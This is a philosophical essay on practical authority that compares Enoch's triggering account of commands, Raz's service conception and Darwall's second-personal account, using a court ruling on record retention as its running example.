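A mother satisfies all of these conditions whether she tells her seven-year-old to go to his room or asks him to. In *Authority and Reason-Giving* (2014), Enoch distinguishes authority from requests by defining it as "the power to robustly give duties", a phrase that Edmundson quotes.

A command differs from a request in that the person who issues it intends to impose a duty. This fits a remark by Raz, which Owens quotes, that authorities impose duties "simply by expressing an intention to do so". The choice of words doesn't distinguish the two. In an example from Lewis, a kindly bus mechanic called Bronwen says to her apprentice, "Please would you change the oils". Most people would call this a request, but an apprentice who thought she was free to decline would have badly misunderstood it. A duty can also arise without a command. The pedestrian on the crossing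 gives the driver a duty to stop without having any authority over her, and Enoch thinks people sometimes have a duty to do what others merely ask.

Enoch's Hebrew article, which is his own version of the 2014 one, restates the three conditions accordingly. A attempts to command B to do something if and only if, and because:

1. A intends to give B a duty to do it, and communicates this intention to B.
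2. A intends that B recognise this intention.
3. A intends that the duty's role in getting B to act should depend, in an appropriate way, on B's having recognised the intention to impose it.

Enoch worded the third condition differently in English, and he now considers that wording a bad slip. The new wording makes recognition of the intention matter to how the duty influences B, but leaves open whether B must recognise the intention to have the duty. That seems right for courts. If the manager left the ruling unopened in her in-tray, the judges would not have intended the duty to begin only when she read it.

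Enoch supports the definition with a case where people disagree about whether someone has authority. Suppose an ordinary passenger shouts "everyone to the right" during an emergency. If people are likely to follow and moving together is the best way to save lives, everyone has a duty to move right. Enoch thinks that people who deny she has authority over the other passengers are best understood as holding that she merely triggered their duty to save lives, as the pedestrian triggers the driver's duty to stop. People who believe she has authority think that she imposed a duty, as a parent does. So both sides seem to accept his definition and disagree about whether she meets it. But if his definition is right, authority isn't rare. Maring (2016), in *What's the Problem with Political Authority?*, points out that ordinary people routinely give each other reasons and duties by speaking, and asks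 why it should be so much harder to show that states can.

Enoch thinks nobody can create a reason without a background reason to trigger, but he sees no reason to think that creating a duty always requires a background duty. He calls this requirement a "duty-out-duty-in principle". If it were true, a court could impose a duty only on people who already had a duty to obey it, and could only direct that duty towards particular actions. This would disappoint anyone who hoped that the court's authority would explain why people must obey it. Enoch thinks authority does sometimes work this way, for example when someone has promised to obey. But if Raz is right that a duty is a reason to act combined with an exclusionary reason, then a person can come to have a duty through a combination of reasons, none of which was a duty beforehand.

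Enoch doesn't commit himself to Raz's view of duties, and he loosens Raz's notion of exclusion. Suppose he is choosing a dessert at dinner with friends. He cares about calories, but counting them will spoil his mood and make him a nuisance to everyone. The calories are still a reason against the richer dessert, but he has a good reason not to think about them. That is a reason against considering something, not against acting on it, so it isn't an exclusionary reason in Raz's sense. Enoch uses the term "quasi-protected reason" for any combination of a reason to do something with a reason not to act on, consider or dwell on some of the reasons against it. He thinks the power to give such reasons robustly is enough for legitimate authority, whether or not they amount to duties.

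An archive with thousands of boxes might well have reasons of this kind, because reconsidering the retention period for every box would waste a great deal of time, even if the manager could determine it as accurately as the court. But if she has already discovered that the court relied on a repealed amendment, a reason not to investigate doesn't give her a reason to ignore what she found. The ruling would then bind her only if she had either an exclusionary reason of Raz's kind or a prior duty to obey.

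### Where Raz's theory fits

Enoch reads Raz's service conception as a theory of which conditional reasons people have, and therefore of which attempts to impose duties can succeed. If the court passes Raz's test, the manager has a conditional reason to do as it rules and to set aside some of her reasons for doing otherwise. The judges trigger that reason by ruling, which explains what changed between Monday and Tuesday.

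Raz has claimed that his theory also covers people who already have a duty to obey. Someone who has promised to obey, for example, will almost trivially conform better to her reasons by obeying, since the promise is among the strongest of them. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz objects that Raz's test explains nothing in such cases, because the promise already explains why she must obey. Enoch agrees, but thinks the test can still explain authority over people who had no prior duty to obey.

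Enoch also thinks he can improve on Raz. Raz often uses an alarm clock as an example of something that gives people protected reasons, and Darwall objects that alarm clocks have no authority. Enoch agrees with Darwall. An alarm clock can give its owner reasons, possibly even protected ones, but only by triggering them, because it has no intentions. Enoch's three conditions imply that only people, and bodies enough like people to form and communicate the required intentions, can have authority. Raz would apparently have to add a special rule to get this result.

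But Enoch's point about threats raises a problem here. He argued that the robber's intention contributes nothing to your reason, because you would have the same reason without it. Now suppose that an old reference table, which nobody meant as an instruction, gives the right retention period in 95 cases out of 100, just as the court does. If accuracy is what gives the manager a reason to follow the court, she seems to have the same reason to follow the table. The court's intention to bind her then looks as irrelevant as the robber's. It still helps determine whether the court gave her the reason robustly, but apparently not whether she has one. The problem wouldn't arise if the manager had promised to do whatever the court ordered. The court's intention would then matter, because a reference table doesn't order anything.

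### The ruling on the archive

The manager has a legal reason to keep the records for seven years, but Enoch thinks this doesn't show that she has a genuine reason to keep them. Chess players have chess reasons not to move into check, and a man whose rival has insulted him may have a reason of macho honour to challenge the rival to a duel, but it remains an open question whether he has any genuine reason to do so. Enoch compares "legal reason" to "imaginary friend", since having an imaginary friend doesn't mean having a friend. Courts typically give legal reasons by triggering a standing legal reason to do as courts order. The constitutive model might apply to something as basic as a constitution, because having a legal reason to do something could simply consist in the constitution's requiring it. But the manager wants to know whether she has a genuine reason to keep the records. Enoch thinks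 that laws in decent legal systems often give people genuine reasons, but that exceptionally stupid or corrupt laws may give them none.

Suppose the judges intend to put the archive under a duty, communicate this in their ruling, and intend the manager to keep the records because the ruling requires it. Several judges, let alone a legislature, may not be able to share such intentions. If they can, the ruling is an attempt to impose a duty robustly. The threatened fine works like the price of milk, since it triggers the manager's reason to save the archive money. If she keeps the records only to avoid the fine, the ruling hasn't influenced her as the judges intended, but she may still have the duty.

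Now suppose a clerk forged the ruling. He intends to give the manager a duty, and she believes she has one and acts on it. But she has no background reason to do as the clerk says, so he has not given her a duty, although nobody could blame her for keeping the records.

A genuine ruling succeeds only if there is a background reason to do as the court rules. Enoch mentions several possible sources of such reasons. People who agree or promise to obey usually have a duty to do so, and the archive might have agreed to let the court settle the matter. Enoch doesn't think consent can justify the authority of states, but he can explain why people find the idea attractive, since real consent would supply the prior duty. People may also have a duty of fairness to accept the results of fair procedures. If the archive argued its case before the court and would have expected its opponents to accept defeat,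 perhaps it should accept defeat too. Enoch also mentions Raz's answer, which depends on the court's greater accuracy.

Some of these background reasons may no longer apply after the manager discovers that the court misread the statute. An agreement to accept the court's decision would normally cover mistaken decisions, since it would settle little if either side could withdraw after finding an error. A duty of fairness might cover them too. It is less clear that a reason based on the court's accuracy still applies once she can see exactly where the court went wrong. Hurd would accept none of the three as a reason to obey. Enoch can agree with her that the judges did not create the manager's reason to do as they rule. He doesn't claim to have shown that the manager has such a reason, and he says that most of the work of explaining when political authorities are legitimate remains to be done.

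## Darwall's account: authority as standing to hold others accountable

On Raz's theory, an equally accurate reference table seems to give the manager as much reason to keep the records as the court does. Stephen Darwall starts from what happens when she ignores each of them. Ignoring the table, or the professor's advice, may be a mistake, but nobody can complain that she disobeyed, whereas the court can call her to account for ignoring its order. Darwall thinks practical authority consists in the standing to make a demand of someone and to hold that person to it.

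### Two reasons to move a foot

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, asks how you might give someone a reason to stop standing on your foot. One way is to make him notice that you are in pain and want the pain to stop. He will then see your pain as something bad that there is reason to end. That reason is agent-neutral, meaning we can state it without mentioning the person whose reason it is. It applies to anyone who could relieve your pain, and it applies to him because he is well placed to do so. You needn't speak to him, since a whimper might have the same effect.

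You could instead demand that he get off your foot. You might do this as the person whose foot it is, claiming a right against him, as a member of the moral community, whose members hold one another accountable for stepping on each other's feet, or as both. The reason you give him is then agent-relative. It concerns what he is doing to another person and what other people can demand of him.

You can have one of these two kinds of reason without the other. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, imagines that you could interfere with one person's choices, and that seeing this would shock someone else out of interfering with another person in exactly the same way. One person suffers interference whatever you do, so the badness of interference gives you no reason to hold back. But the person you would interfere with can still demand that you leave him alone.

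If the man on your foot accepts your demand as valid, he accepts that you have the authority to make it and that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays where he is. Darwall calls the reason you have given him a second-personal reason. Its validity depends on relations of authority and accountability between people, and therefore on one person being able to address it to another.

A reason can be very strong, and can concern how to treat others, without being second-personal. Darwall imagines a man who avoids stepping on feet because he accepts a norm against it, but who denies that anyone, even God, has the authority to demand this of him. He may treat the norm as overriding everything else, but he can't consistently think that you have a right to have him stay off your foot, or that he would owe you an answer if he stepped on it. Logic also requires people not to believe things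 that contradict what follows from what they know, but ordinarily nobody has the standing to demand this of them. Two people working out a problem together do have the standing to demand it of each other, because they have taken on a common goal. Darwall thinks moral obligations are different. He follows John Stuart Mill, who compared a duty to a debt that others may exact, and concludes that anyone morally obligated to do something must be responsible to someone for doing it.

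The man presumably had an obligation to keep off your foot before you complained. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* sees a paradox here, since Darwall claims both that addressing a demand gives people reasons they would not otherwise have had and that all moral obligations are second-personal in this way. Darwall's interview with Dall'Agnol (2006), *Morality from the Second-Person Standpoint*, suggests a way out. He said there that a second-personal reason wouldn't have existed without the relevant authority. You have the authority to demand that people keep off your foot whether or not you use it, so on this reading your complaint calls the man to account for an obligation he already had. Orders seem to work differently, because a soldier has no reason to do ten push-ups until someone with the authority to order them gives the order. The court's ruling is more like the order than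 like your complaint.

### Four concepts in a circle

Darwall defines second-personal reasons together with three other notions:

- **Practical authority:** One person has practical authority over another if and only if the other has a second-personal reason to comply with the first person's valid demands and is accountable to the first person for doing so.
- **Accountability:** One person is accountable to another if and only if the other has the authority to make valid demands that give the first person a second-personal reason to comply.
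- **Valid demand:** A demand is valid if the person making it has the practical authority to make it, so that the recipient has a second-personal reason to comply and some responsibility to that person for complying.
- **Second-personal reason:** This is a reason that consists in, or derives from, a valid demand by someone with practical authority over the agent, who is therefore accountable for complying.

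Each of Darwall's definitions uses the others. Star and Delmas (2011) point out in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* that Darwall welcomes this circularity. "Debt", "debtor" and "creditor" are circular in a similar way. We explain each using the other two, and there could be no debts without debtors or creditors. Such definitions can be true, and useful to people who already have some understanding of the concepts.

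Darwall draws the stronger conclusion that there is no way into the circle from outside. Premises that don't mention authority, accountability or demands can't entail a conclusion that does. Even if it would be good for everyone to do what a certain person told them, it doesn't follow that this person may demand it. Darwall doesn't think this rules out utilitarianism, because a utilitarian could start from inside the circle. In the interview with Dall'Agnol, he suggests that someone might argue that people have equal authority to make claims on one another, and that what each can claim is equal attention to their preferences.

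Darwall's circle of concepts doesn't establish whether courts have authority, and critics have charged him with assuming standing instead of explaining it. But he also argues, from what people commit themselves to when they make demands, that everyone who can make and answer demands has some standing.

### What a sergeant has to assume

Suppose a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups. Darwall argues that by giving the order, she commits herself to recognising an authority that she and the private share, even though she can give him orders and he can't give her any.

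When the sergeant orders the private to do push-ups, she holds him responsible for doing them. She must therefore think that others could rightly blame him if he failed to do them without an adequate excuse. To blame someone is to think that he is at fault and that he should be able to see this for himself. Darwall contrasts this with advice. You can tell a friend to trust you and take his medicine without supposing that he could see why he should, because whether the medicine is good for him doesn't depend on what he can appreciate. But it makes little sense to hold him responsible for ignoring a reason that he couldn't appreciate even after someone pointed it out.

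The sergeant has to assume that the private can recognise her authority, do the push-ups because of it, and blame himself if he doesn't. If he holds himself responsible, he makes the same demand of himself that she makes of him, so she must also assume that he has the authority to make it. Darwall infers that her special authority to hold the private accountable must ultimately rest on an authority that they share as free and rational people.

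He supports this by comparing a warning with a threat of the same punishment. If the private looks likely to disobey, the sergeant may remind him that she can put him in detention. Someone with no authority over him could threaten to lock him up for just as long. The sergeant must think her warning differs from this threat, or she would have to admit that she is only coercing him. Schaab's *Kant and the Second Person* describes the contrast as one between holding people accountable and "goading" them. Someone who goads the private appeals to things he wants or fears anyway. The sergeant, even if she mentions detention, is trying to get him to act because he himself recognizes that her order is legitimate.

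Darwall credits parts of this argument to Samuel Pufendorf and Johann Gottlieb Fichte. Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century jurist, thought that moral obligations come from God's commands, but he distinguished obligations from mere threats because people under an obligation can recognise that they would deserve the punishment for breaking it. Darwall infers from this that even God could obligate only beings who are able to hold themselves responsible. Fichte, writing in the 1790s, argued that when one person calls on another to act freely, each must treat the other as free. In a passage that Khurana quotes, he says that neither can recognise the other unless the recognition is mutual. Darwall draws from Fichte the idea that anyone who makes a claim on another person presupposes an authority that both of them have.

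Pufendorf's point is easier to accept than Fichte's, and Pufendorf himself thought that God had authority over human beings as their superior. A slave owner could believe that his slaves can see that they ought to obey him and can feel guilty when they don't. He would seem to credit them with everything Pufendorf requires, without thinking that they can demand anything of him. Darwall could reply that the owner must still distinguish his supposedly legitimate orders from coercion, and must admit that coercing people without authority would wrong them. If so, the slaves have at least one claim, which is not to be coerced without authority, and they have it against the owner too if he has no real authority over them. This is a good reply, but Darwall would need a further argument to show that people who all have this one claim also have equal authority to make demands.

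The capacities that the sergeant has to assume the private has make up what Darwall calls second-personal competence. They include being able to:

1. recognise that someone is making a demand, and appreciate the authority behind it if it is legitimate;
2. act on the demand because of that authority, and not only because of what will happen otherwise;
3. make the same demand of oneself, from a point of view shared with the person who made it, and hold oneself responsible for complying.

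People hold themselves responsible partly through guilt, which they express by admitting fault, apologising and making amends. According to Schaab, Darwall also thinks that this competence requires reasoning that doesn't depend on the content of any particular demand. The man on your foot must be able to ask what people could demand of one another simply as people who make and answer demands. Darwall identifies this ability with Kant's autonomy of the will, the will's capacity to be a law to itself. Schaab therefore reads Darwall as holding that a demand obligates someone only if it is also one that people could make of each other from this shared point of view. This corrects a common misreading, on which a demand obligates someone just because another person has made it.

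Competence is a capacity, so a private who understands the order but refuses to obey it still has competence. In the interview, Dall'Agnol asks Darwall about someone who seems to act freely but is under hypnosis. Darwall answers that he couldn't intelligibly hold this person responsible if he knew about the hypnosis. He says we are "making a bet" on the freedom of everyone we hold responsible, and we might lose it. He also denies that those who lack competence therefore have no claims. They can't be responsible to us, but we might still be responsible to them, and they might have rights that trustees can claim on their behalf.

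### The financial adviser

Raz's service conception conflicts with Darwall's claim that practical authority can't be derived from facts outside his circle of second-personal concepts. If a court can acquire authority because people conform better to their reasons by following it, then facts about knowledge and results are enough to give someone practical authority. Darwall therefore has to show that someone can meet Raz's test without having authority.

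Darwall uses an example to distinguish benefiting people from having authority over them. Parents may sometimes make a small child eat broccoli because it is good for her. When she comes home to visit in middle age, even urging her to eat it over her protests would be objectionable. Darwall thinks her parents would be failing to respect her authority to decide for herself, even if they had considered how much making her own choices matters to her and correctly concluded that she would still be better off if they insisted. Raz could accept this, because his independence condition would leave the choice to her.

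Darwall's example of a financial adviser, which McBride (2011) quotes in full in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, is meant to rule out that reply. Darwall has prudential reasons to save for his retirement, apart from any obligation to support himself or others. He would act on these reasons better if he simply followed a financial expert's directives, and he has no sufficient reason not to. He stipulates that he would do best by treating her as though she had the standing to tell him what to do, rather than by treating her opinions as good advice. Even so, she doesn't seem to have that standing. If he spends the money on a boat instead, he may be foolish, but he hasn't disobeyed anyone with a right to his obedience.

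McBride points out that the example doesn't presuppose Darwall's theory. Raz himself says that people who exercise authority appeal to a duty to obey, and nothing in the example seems to put Darwall under such a duty.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall argues that better conformity is the wrong kind of reason for authority. He draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued that the good effects of blaming people are the wrong kind of reason for holding them responsible. If publicly blaming an innocent driver would make the roads safer, officials might have some reason to do it, but that wouldn't make her blameworthy. Similarly, the benefits of treating the adviser's directives as binding may be a reason to treat them that way, but they don't make the directives binding.

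Star and Delmas reply that this diagnosis will persuade only people who already accept Darwall's approach. Raz thinks that if drivers do better by treating a speed limit as binding, then it does give them a pre-emptive reason, and they aren't just pretending. Star and Delmas therefore concentrate on examples, such as a man who hires a life coach to improve his discipline. When the coach orders him out of bed at seven, they think the order binds him, and that others could criticise him for ignoring it, on grounds of prudence if not morality. They suspect that people hesitate to say this because people rarely know what is best for other adults. They would find it natural to call a teacher a practical authority if she knew exactly what was best for her student and he had good grounds to believe that she knew. They are even willing to call a reliable alarm clock a practical authority.

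The contract with the coach might make the difference. To test this, Star and Delmas compare him with a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about your life and then turns up with a directive. They say Raz can explain that the stranger lacks authority because you have no good grounds to trust him. But suppose he shows you his records, and you become as sure of his judgement as you would be of any coach's. You would now be unwise to ignore him, but he still doesn't seem entitled to order you out of bed, or to demand an explanation if you stay there. So a lack of trust doesn't seem to explain why he lacks authority. Star and Delmas can use "authority" for anyone whose directives people ought to follow, but courts claim more than that, and a court would not treat the manager who disobeyed its order as merely imprudent.

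### Raz's reply

In *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, Raz (2010) agrees with Darwall that the adviser has no practical authority over him, but denies that she passes his own test for authority. Raz thinks she has only theoretical authority. Because she is an expert, Darwall should believe that if he invests in a pension fund, it should be the one she has chosen. Once he believes this, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do, so he would gain nothing more by treating her directive as binding.

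McBride reconstructs the reply from two principles:

- **Knowledge-symmetry:** If two people have the same knowledge about a question once one of them has instructed the other on it, the instruction doesn't pass Raz's test on that question.
- **Subject-KK:** One person has authority over another on a question only if she knows better than he does what he should do, and he is able to know that she knows better.

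Because Darwall can know that the adviser is an expert, he can learn from her instruction which fund to choose. But once he has learned this, she no longer has the advantage that might have given her authority. The same happens with each new question she instructs him on, so she never acquires authority over his investments in general. If he couldn't tell that she was an expert, he would learn from her instruction only what she thought. McBride tries only to work out what the reply depends on, and doesn't say whether the reply succeeds.

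Taken by itself, the first principle oddly allows the adviser to have authority over a client who stubbornly refuses to believe her, since she still knows better than he does, even though she has none over clients who trust her. Raz's more general explanation avoids this result. He suggests that his test isn't met when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it expresses an expert's view, and that view doesn't depend on the expert's giving the instruction.

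A law about which side of the road to drive on is different because it makes one side correct, by leading drivers to expect each other to use it. Before the legislature chooses, it knows no more than drivers do about which side is correct. Raz also mentions directives that fix a boundary where reasons leave it vague.

This reply answers the counterexample to Raz, but it makes the court's authority harder for him to defend. The court seemed to have authority over the manager because it was more accurate, which makes it look like the financial adviser. If the manager believes the ruling, she knows what the court knows about the retention period, and the court's greater skill gives her no further reason to obey. If she doesn't believe it because she has found the repealed amendment, the court's skill doesn't help on this question either. Hurd would say much the same about both cases.

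Raz could answer that the court also settles what people are to do. Litigants, archives and the people named in the records may all need to rely on one period, even if it isn't the one the statute requires. Or the statute might have said only that archives must keep records for "a reasonable time", and a ruling of seven years would then make the requirement precise. In both cases the manager has her reason only because the court ruled, so no expert could have told her about it in advance. But the court's authority would then rest on its usefulness in settling such questions, and its skill at reading statutes would matter much less than it first seemed. Star and Delmas describe a related difficulty for Raz. If he requires subjects to know very little about an authority, it is implausible that the authority binds them, but if he requires them to know a great deal, only theoretical authority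 may be left.

Raz also thinks he and Darwall are working on different problems. Raz wants to explain the power to impose new duties, and he reads Darwall as asking who may demand that people perform duties they already have. That reading fits the case of the man on your foot, but it doesn't fit the sergeant, who gives the private a new duty to do push-ups.

### From accountability to pre-emption

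Darwall accepts Raz's claim that authoritative directives create pre-emptive reasons but explains it differently. He sums up his explanation in a slogan quoted by Star and Delmas: "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable".

Suppose that the private doesn't do his push-ups. When the sergeant asks why, he says that he weighed her order against his tiredness and decided to rest. If that were an adequate answer, he would have been accountable only for considering the order. Darwall allows that people may owe each other only consideration of some claims, not compliance, but the sergeant demanded push-ups. The private's tiredness still makes them unpleasant, but he can't use it to justify not doing them. A broken arm would be an adequate excuse. We can therefore work out which reasons the order excludes by asking which ones wouldn't be an adequate answer for disobeying it.

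Raz argues that people should let a directive replace their own weighing of reasons because they will make fewer mistakes if they do. On Darwall's account, the private can't rely on his own weighing because the sergeant was entitled to make the decision and he answers to her for carrying it out. Darwall's account here resembles Adams's version of exclusion, which concerns the facts that count towards a choice, not what privately moves someone.

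Darwall's slogan seems too broad. Darwall says that the man who avoids stepping on people's feet but is accountable to nobody could still regard the norm he follows as giving him pre-emptive reasons. McMyler reports that Linda Zagzebski thinks there are also pre-emptive reasons for belief. Someone who lets an expert's opinion replace his own needn't be accountable to the expert for what he believes. Darwall's argument is more convincing if it covers only the pre-emptive reasons that demands create, which is all he needs for the court.

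Suppose the court has the standing to demand that the archive keep its records for seven years. If the manager deletes them after five, she can't defend herself by saying that privacy mattered more, or that she reads statutes better than the judges do. If she has found the repealed amendment, she has an excellent ground for an appeal. But she would be appealing to someone with the authority to withdraw the demand, and until it is withdrawn she remains accountable for keeping the records. Her discovery shows that the court made a mistake, not that it lacked standing to decide. Likewise, the sergeant may have the authority to order push-ups that do the private no good, though probably not to order the private to paint the sergeant's house.

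On this account, the reference table couldn't replace the court, because the manager isn't accountable to a table. The fine, like the private's detention, counts as holding her responsible only if the court already had the authority to make its demand.

So far, the privacy of the people named in the records has been a consideration in favour of deletion. But some of them may have a right that the archive delete their records after five years. According to *Bipolar Obligation*, an obligation is owed to a particular person when that person can choose whether to demand its performance and can personally hold the person who owes it accountable. Someone with such a right could insist on deletion or waive the right. If they insisted, the manager would face two demands, and the court would need authority over that person's claim as well as over the manager.

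This account of the manager's duty depends on the court's having standing, which Darwall doesn't infer from courts' claims to have it. He thinks genuine authority must be justifiable to the people under it, in terms consistent with the equal authority of everyone who can make and answer demands. Good results can be part of that justification, but he doesn't think they can establish authority by themselves. If the manager asks what entitles this court to make demands of her, its judges' skill at reading statutes isn't a sufficient answer.

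## Whether every command needs a prior reason behind it

Enoch thinks a court can bind the manager only by triggering a reason she already has for following its rulings, because otherwise it would be creating a reason out of nothing. Darwall thinks some reasons exist only because people can address demands to one another.

Enoch and Darwall could both accept that the manager had a reason, even before the ruling, to do whatever the court ruled. Enoch would say this reason is part of why the court has authority over her, whereas Darwall would say she has the reason because of the court's authority.

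### Threats, orders and beliefs

In *Against triggering accounts of robust reason-giving*, Monti (2021) argues that we should stop explaining requests and commands as triggering. He first objects that Enoch's account covers too much.

Suppose we change the example of the dictator's son so that the father is angry only with people who understood that the boy was giving an order and then ignored it. Your reason to obey now depends on your having recognised the boy's intention, and the boy, who knows his father's habits, intends this. You also have a background reason to protect the people his father would hurt. All of Enoch's conditions seem to hold, and since protecting innocent people is a duty, the boy seems to have the power to give you duties robustly, which is how Enoch defines authority. But the boy has no more authority than before.

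Monti also objects that Enoch can't adequately distinguish threats from robust reason-giving. Enoch's robber doesn't care how you take his threat, but some people who make threats do. A gang leader who wants respect might shoot only those who understood that he was ordering them about and defied him. There would be no danger if he didn't intend to give orders, or if nobody recognised that intention, so his intention matters to your reason in a way the robber's doesn't.

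Enoch could reply by restricting which background reasons count. He could say that people don't give reasons robustly when the only reason they trigger is to avoid what somebody will do to those who disobey. That excludes the boy and the gang leader but still allows for promises, fairness and the court's accuracy.

The restriction sorts these cases correctly, but Enoch would have to explain why penalties differ from other bad consequences of refusing. Part of your reason to do what a friend asks, for example, may be that refusing would hurt her. Darwall has a simpler explanation, that the gang leader has no standing to demand anything. Enoch can use it only if he first explains standing in terms of background reasons.

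Both cases include a background reason, so neither undermines Enoch's claim that commands need one. At most, they show that he hasn't said which ways of triggering a reason count as commanding.

Monti's remaining objection concerns reasons for belief, which he thinks nobody can give robustly. If a colleague orders you to believe that the statute requires seven years, the order gives you no reason to believe it. But people can trigger reasons for belief. Someone who leaves footprints in the snow gives you a reason to believe that she has passed, because you already had reason to believe this if you saw her footprints. If robust reason-giving is only a special way of triggering reasons, why can't people trigger reasons for belief by giving orders?

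Enoch has a good answer. Reasons to believe something are usually evidence that it is true, and your colleague's order isn't evidence about the statute, so it has no background reason to trigger. A teacher who tells her class the date of a treaty is a harder case, since she may well intend them to believe it because she said so. But a pupil who found the same date in the teacher's private notes would have about as good a reason to believe it, so the teacher's intention to give the class a reason contributes as little as the robber's does.

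Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, compares talking to someone with commanding them to think certain thoughts, though not necessarily to believe them. This fits Enoch's answer, since you can decide to consider an idea because someone asked you to, but you can't decide to believe it. Anyone who agrees with Zagzebski that there are authorities over belief will reject Monti's assumption instead. Either way, this objection is the weakest of the three.

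### Giving reasons directly

Monti suggests that when people give reasons robustly, they do so directly, "without explanatory intermediaries". On this view, you have a reason to read Enoch's draft because he asked you to, and no reason you already had is needed to explain why his request gave you this one.

Enoch would ask why a request gives you a reason when praise of the draft doesn't, and why his request gives you one when a stranger's might not. Monti could answer that friendship puts Enoch in a position to ask, without itself being a reason to do as he asks. Similarly, being an adult puts someone in a position to make a contract but isn't a reason to keep one. That answer would leave unclear why friendship puts him in this position.

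Enoch's own explanation doesn't go much further, however. He writes that there is presumably a general reason to do as he asks, within limits and in certain contexts. This comes close to saying that his requests give people reasons because people have reason to do what he requests. For a background reason to explain why a request gives people reasons, we need grounds for believing in it other than the fact that the request does so.

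Many requests have such grounds. Edmundson suggests that complying with a request pleases the person who made it, and that there is normally some reason to give people pleasure. Lewis accepts that requests need prior conditional reasons, but doesn't think Enoch can explain why it is up to the recipient whether to comply. If you already had a conditional reason to read the draft, the request gives you a reason to read it, but nothing so far makes it up to you whether to act on that reason.

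Lewis therefore thinks that a request works only if the recipient values the person making it, in a way that nobody could insist on. His examples include affection for a niece and admiration for a colleague. If you value someone in this way, you have reason to do things for them, and their request can direct that reason towards a particular thing.

Requests therefore give Monti little reason to abandon background reasons. But neither proposal helps with commands. Courts claim to bind even people who don't care about judges or want to please them. As Edmundson says, giving people reasons is easy, because most reasons are weak, but giving them duties is hard.

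Describing command as a power does not help Monti either. Owens describes commands as exercises of a deontic power, a power to change what people are obligated or permitted to do, and he cites Enoch as a defender of this idea. Enoch and Monti can agree that a court has such a power, but they disagree about whether a prior reason has to explain how it works.

### Because I said so

Edmundson agrees with Enoch that commands trigger moral principles, but he objects to Enoch's further requirement that people who give orders intend others to comply because of the order. He thinks Enoch is generalising from dramatic cases, such as the exasperated parent who snaps "because I say so". Most people who ask for things or give orders don't mind why others comply. Someone asking a favour might prefer that you had your own reasons for doing it, since she would then owe you less. Legislators might even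 set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour without intending that drivers generally obey it.

Edmundson also doubts that people can choose which of their reasons to act on. He cites an experiment in which psychologists told subjects not to think of a white bear, and asked them to say whatever came to mind and press a button each time they thought of one. Most couldn't stop thinking of it. Edmundson conjectures that it is similarly difficult to avoid acting on a reason, and adds that we can't intend others to do what we believe is impossible.

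This is weak evidence against Enoch's account, because he accepts that the person making a request may also want you to act for other reasons. You only have to give the request some weight, which is much easier than not thinking about a bear. Edmundson also points out that people can have legal duties they don't know about, but Enoch's revised definition of a command allows for this.

The point about indifference is harder to answer. Edmundson suggests on Enoch's behalf that legislators intend the law itself to influence drivers if nothing else would get them to slow down. That seems true of most speed limits. But a robber whose victim wasn't afraid of him would presumably also be glad if the victim handed over the wallet just because he said so. If Enoch weakens his condition enough to include indifferent legislators, he will need something else to exclude robbers, such as the restriction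 on penalties.

Edmundson's own account of authority starts from an example of Estlund's. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to fetch bandages for the injured. The passenger knows that the injured need water more. Estlund thinks it would be wrong to fetch water instead, provided that the attendant's mistake is modest. If a child with a booming voice had called for bandages, the passengers might have had reason to follow his lead so that they could act together, but they would have had no reason to put up with his mistakes.

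Edmundson concludes that a genuine authority's directive makes obeying it valuable in itself, even when obeying achieves nothing else. He thinks a dying mother can do something similar by asking her child to visit her grave every Easter. The child could honour her memory in other ways, but this one has become special because she asked for it. He finds it mysterious how an order could have this effect.

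Enoch asked Edmundson, in correspondence, why reasons couldn't explain this tolerance of mistakes without any appeal to value. Edmundson replied that he could say "intrinsic reason" instead without changing the substance of his argument. Enoch can then accept the argument, which shows that a command's background reason must cover modest mistakes as well as correct orders. This adds to Enoch's account by ruling out some obvious candidates, such as the duty to help the injured, which favours fetching water rather than obeying a mistaken order. But Edmundson doesn't think an order can bind anyone without a suitable principle to trigger. If there is no such principle for the flight attendant's order, he accepts that she has no authority.

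### The agent's own standpoint

Rodriguez-Blanco, in *Reasons in Action v Triggering-Reasons*, argues that Enoch leaves out how reasons work for the person acting on them. She expands his example of the grocer. You usually buy two bottles of milk, but today, shopping with a friend, you take only one. Your friend asks why, and you say the price has gone up and you want to save money. He asks why you want to save, and you say you plan to travel to South America. When he asks why you want to go there, you say travelling is attractive and a good way to learn. He can stop asking, because you have reached something you see as good.

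Your friend then finds cheaper milk at another shop. You drive there, find it closed and wait half an hour for it to open. If you had forgotten that you were saving money, you would have gone home. Your reason guides you through the whole trip and keeps you going when something gets in the way. You also know your reason without observing yourself. Rodriguez-Blanco illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a detective follows a man around a supermarket. The detective has to rely on evidence about what the man is doing, whereas the man knows his own reasons directly.

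Rodriguez-Blanco thinks an account of reason-giving should explain how something outside a person, such as a legal rule, can guide her from the inside in this way. She denies that triggering explains this. A court can change the facts that bear on what the manager ought to do even if the manager never takes up the ruling as her reason.

Enoch can reply that he is asking only about normative reasons, and that the manager may have one even if the ruling never moves her. This is a fair reply to the charge that triggering can't give her a reason. But Enoch doesn't fully explain the "appropriate role" that a request should play in the recipient's reasoning, and answering Rodriguez-Blanco's questions about guidance would help explain it.

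Her example also suggests a better reply. Suppose that in the sixth year, a new employee asks the manager why she is still paying to store the boxes. The manager answers that the court ruled that she must. Asked why that matters, she might say that the archive agreed to let the court settle the question, and that people should keep their agreements. Speaking from her own standpoint, she has then given the kind of background reason that Enoch thinks a ruling needs. But she could also have said only that the court was entitled to demand it, and Darwall would accept that as a complete answer.

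### Whether standing is mysterious or redundant

According to Peter (2015), in *Second-personal reason-giving*, Enoch objects to Darwall's second-personal reasons on two grounds. He finds them metaphysically "fishy", because they seem to come out of thin air, and he thinks they are unnecessary, because triggering already explains what Darwall wants to explain.

The first charge draws on the familiar idea that what someone ought to do doesn't follow from facts alone. According to a review of Enoch's work in Jotwell, an online journal, triggering is consistent with this because the new fact only makes an existing "ought" apply. If no earlier "ought" lies behind a sergeant's order, it is hard to see how the sounds she makes could give a private a reason to do push-ups.

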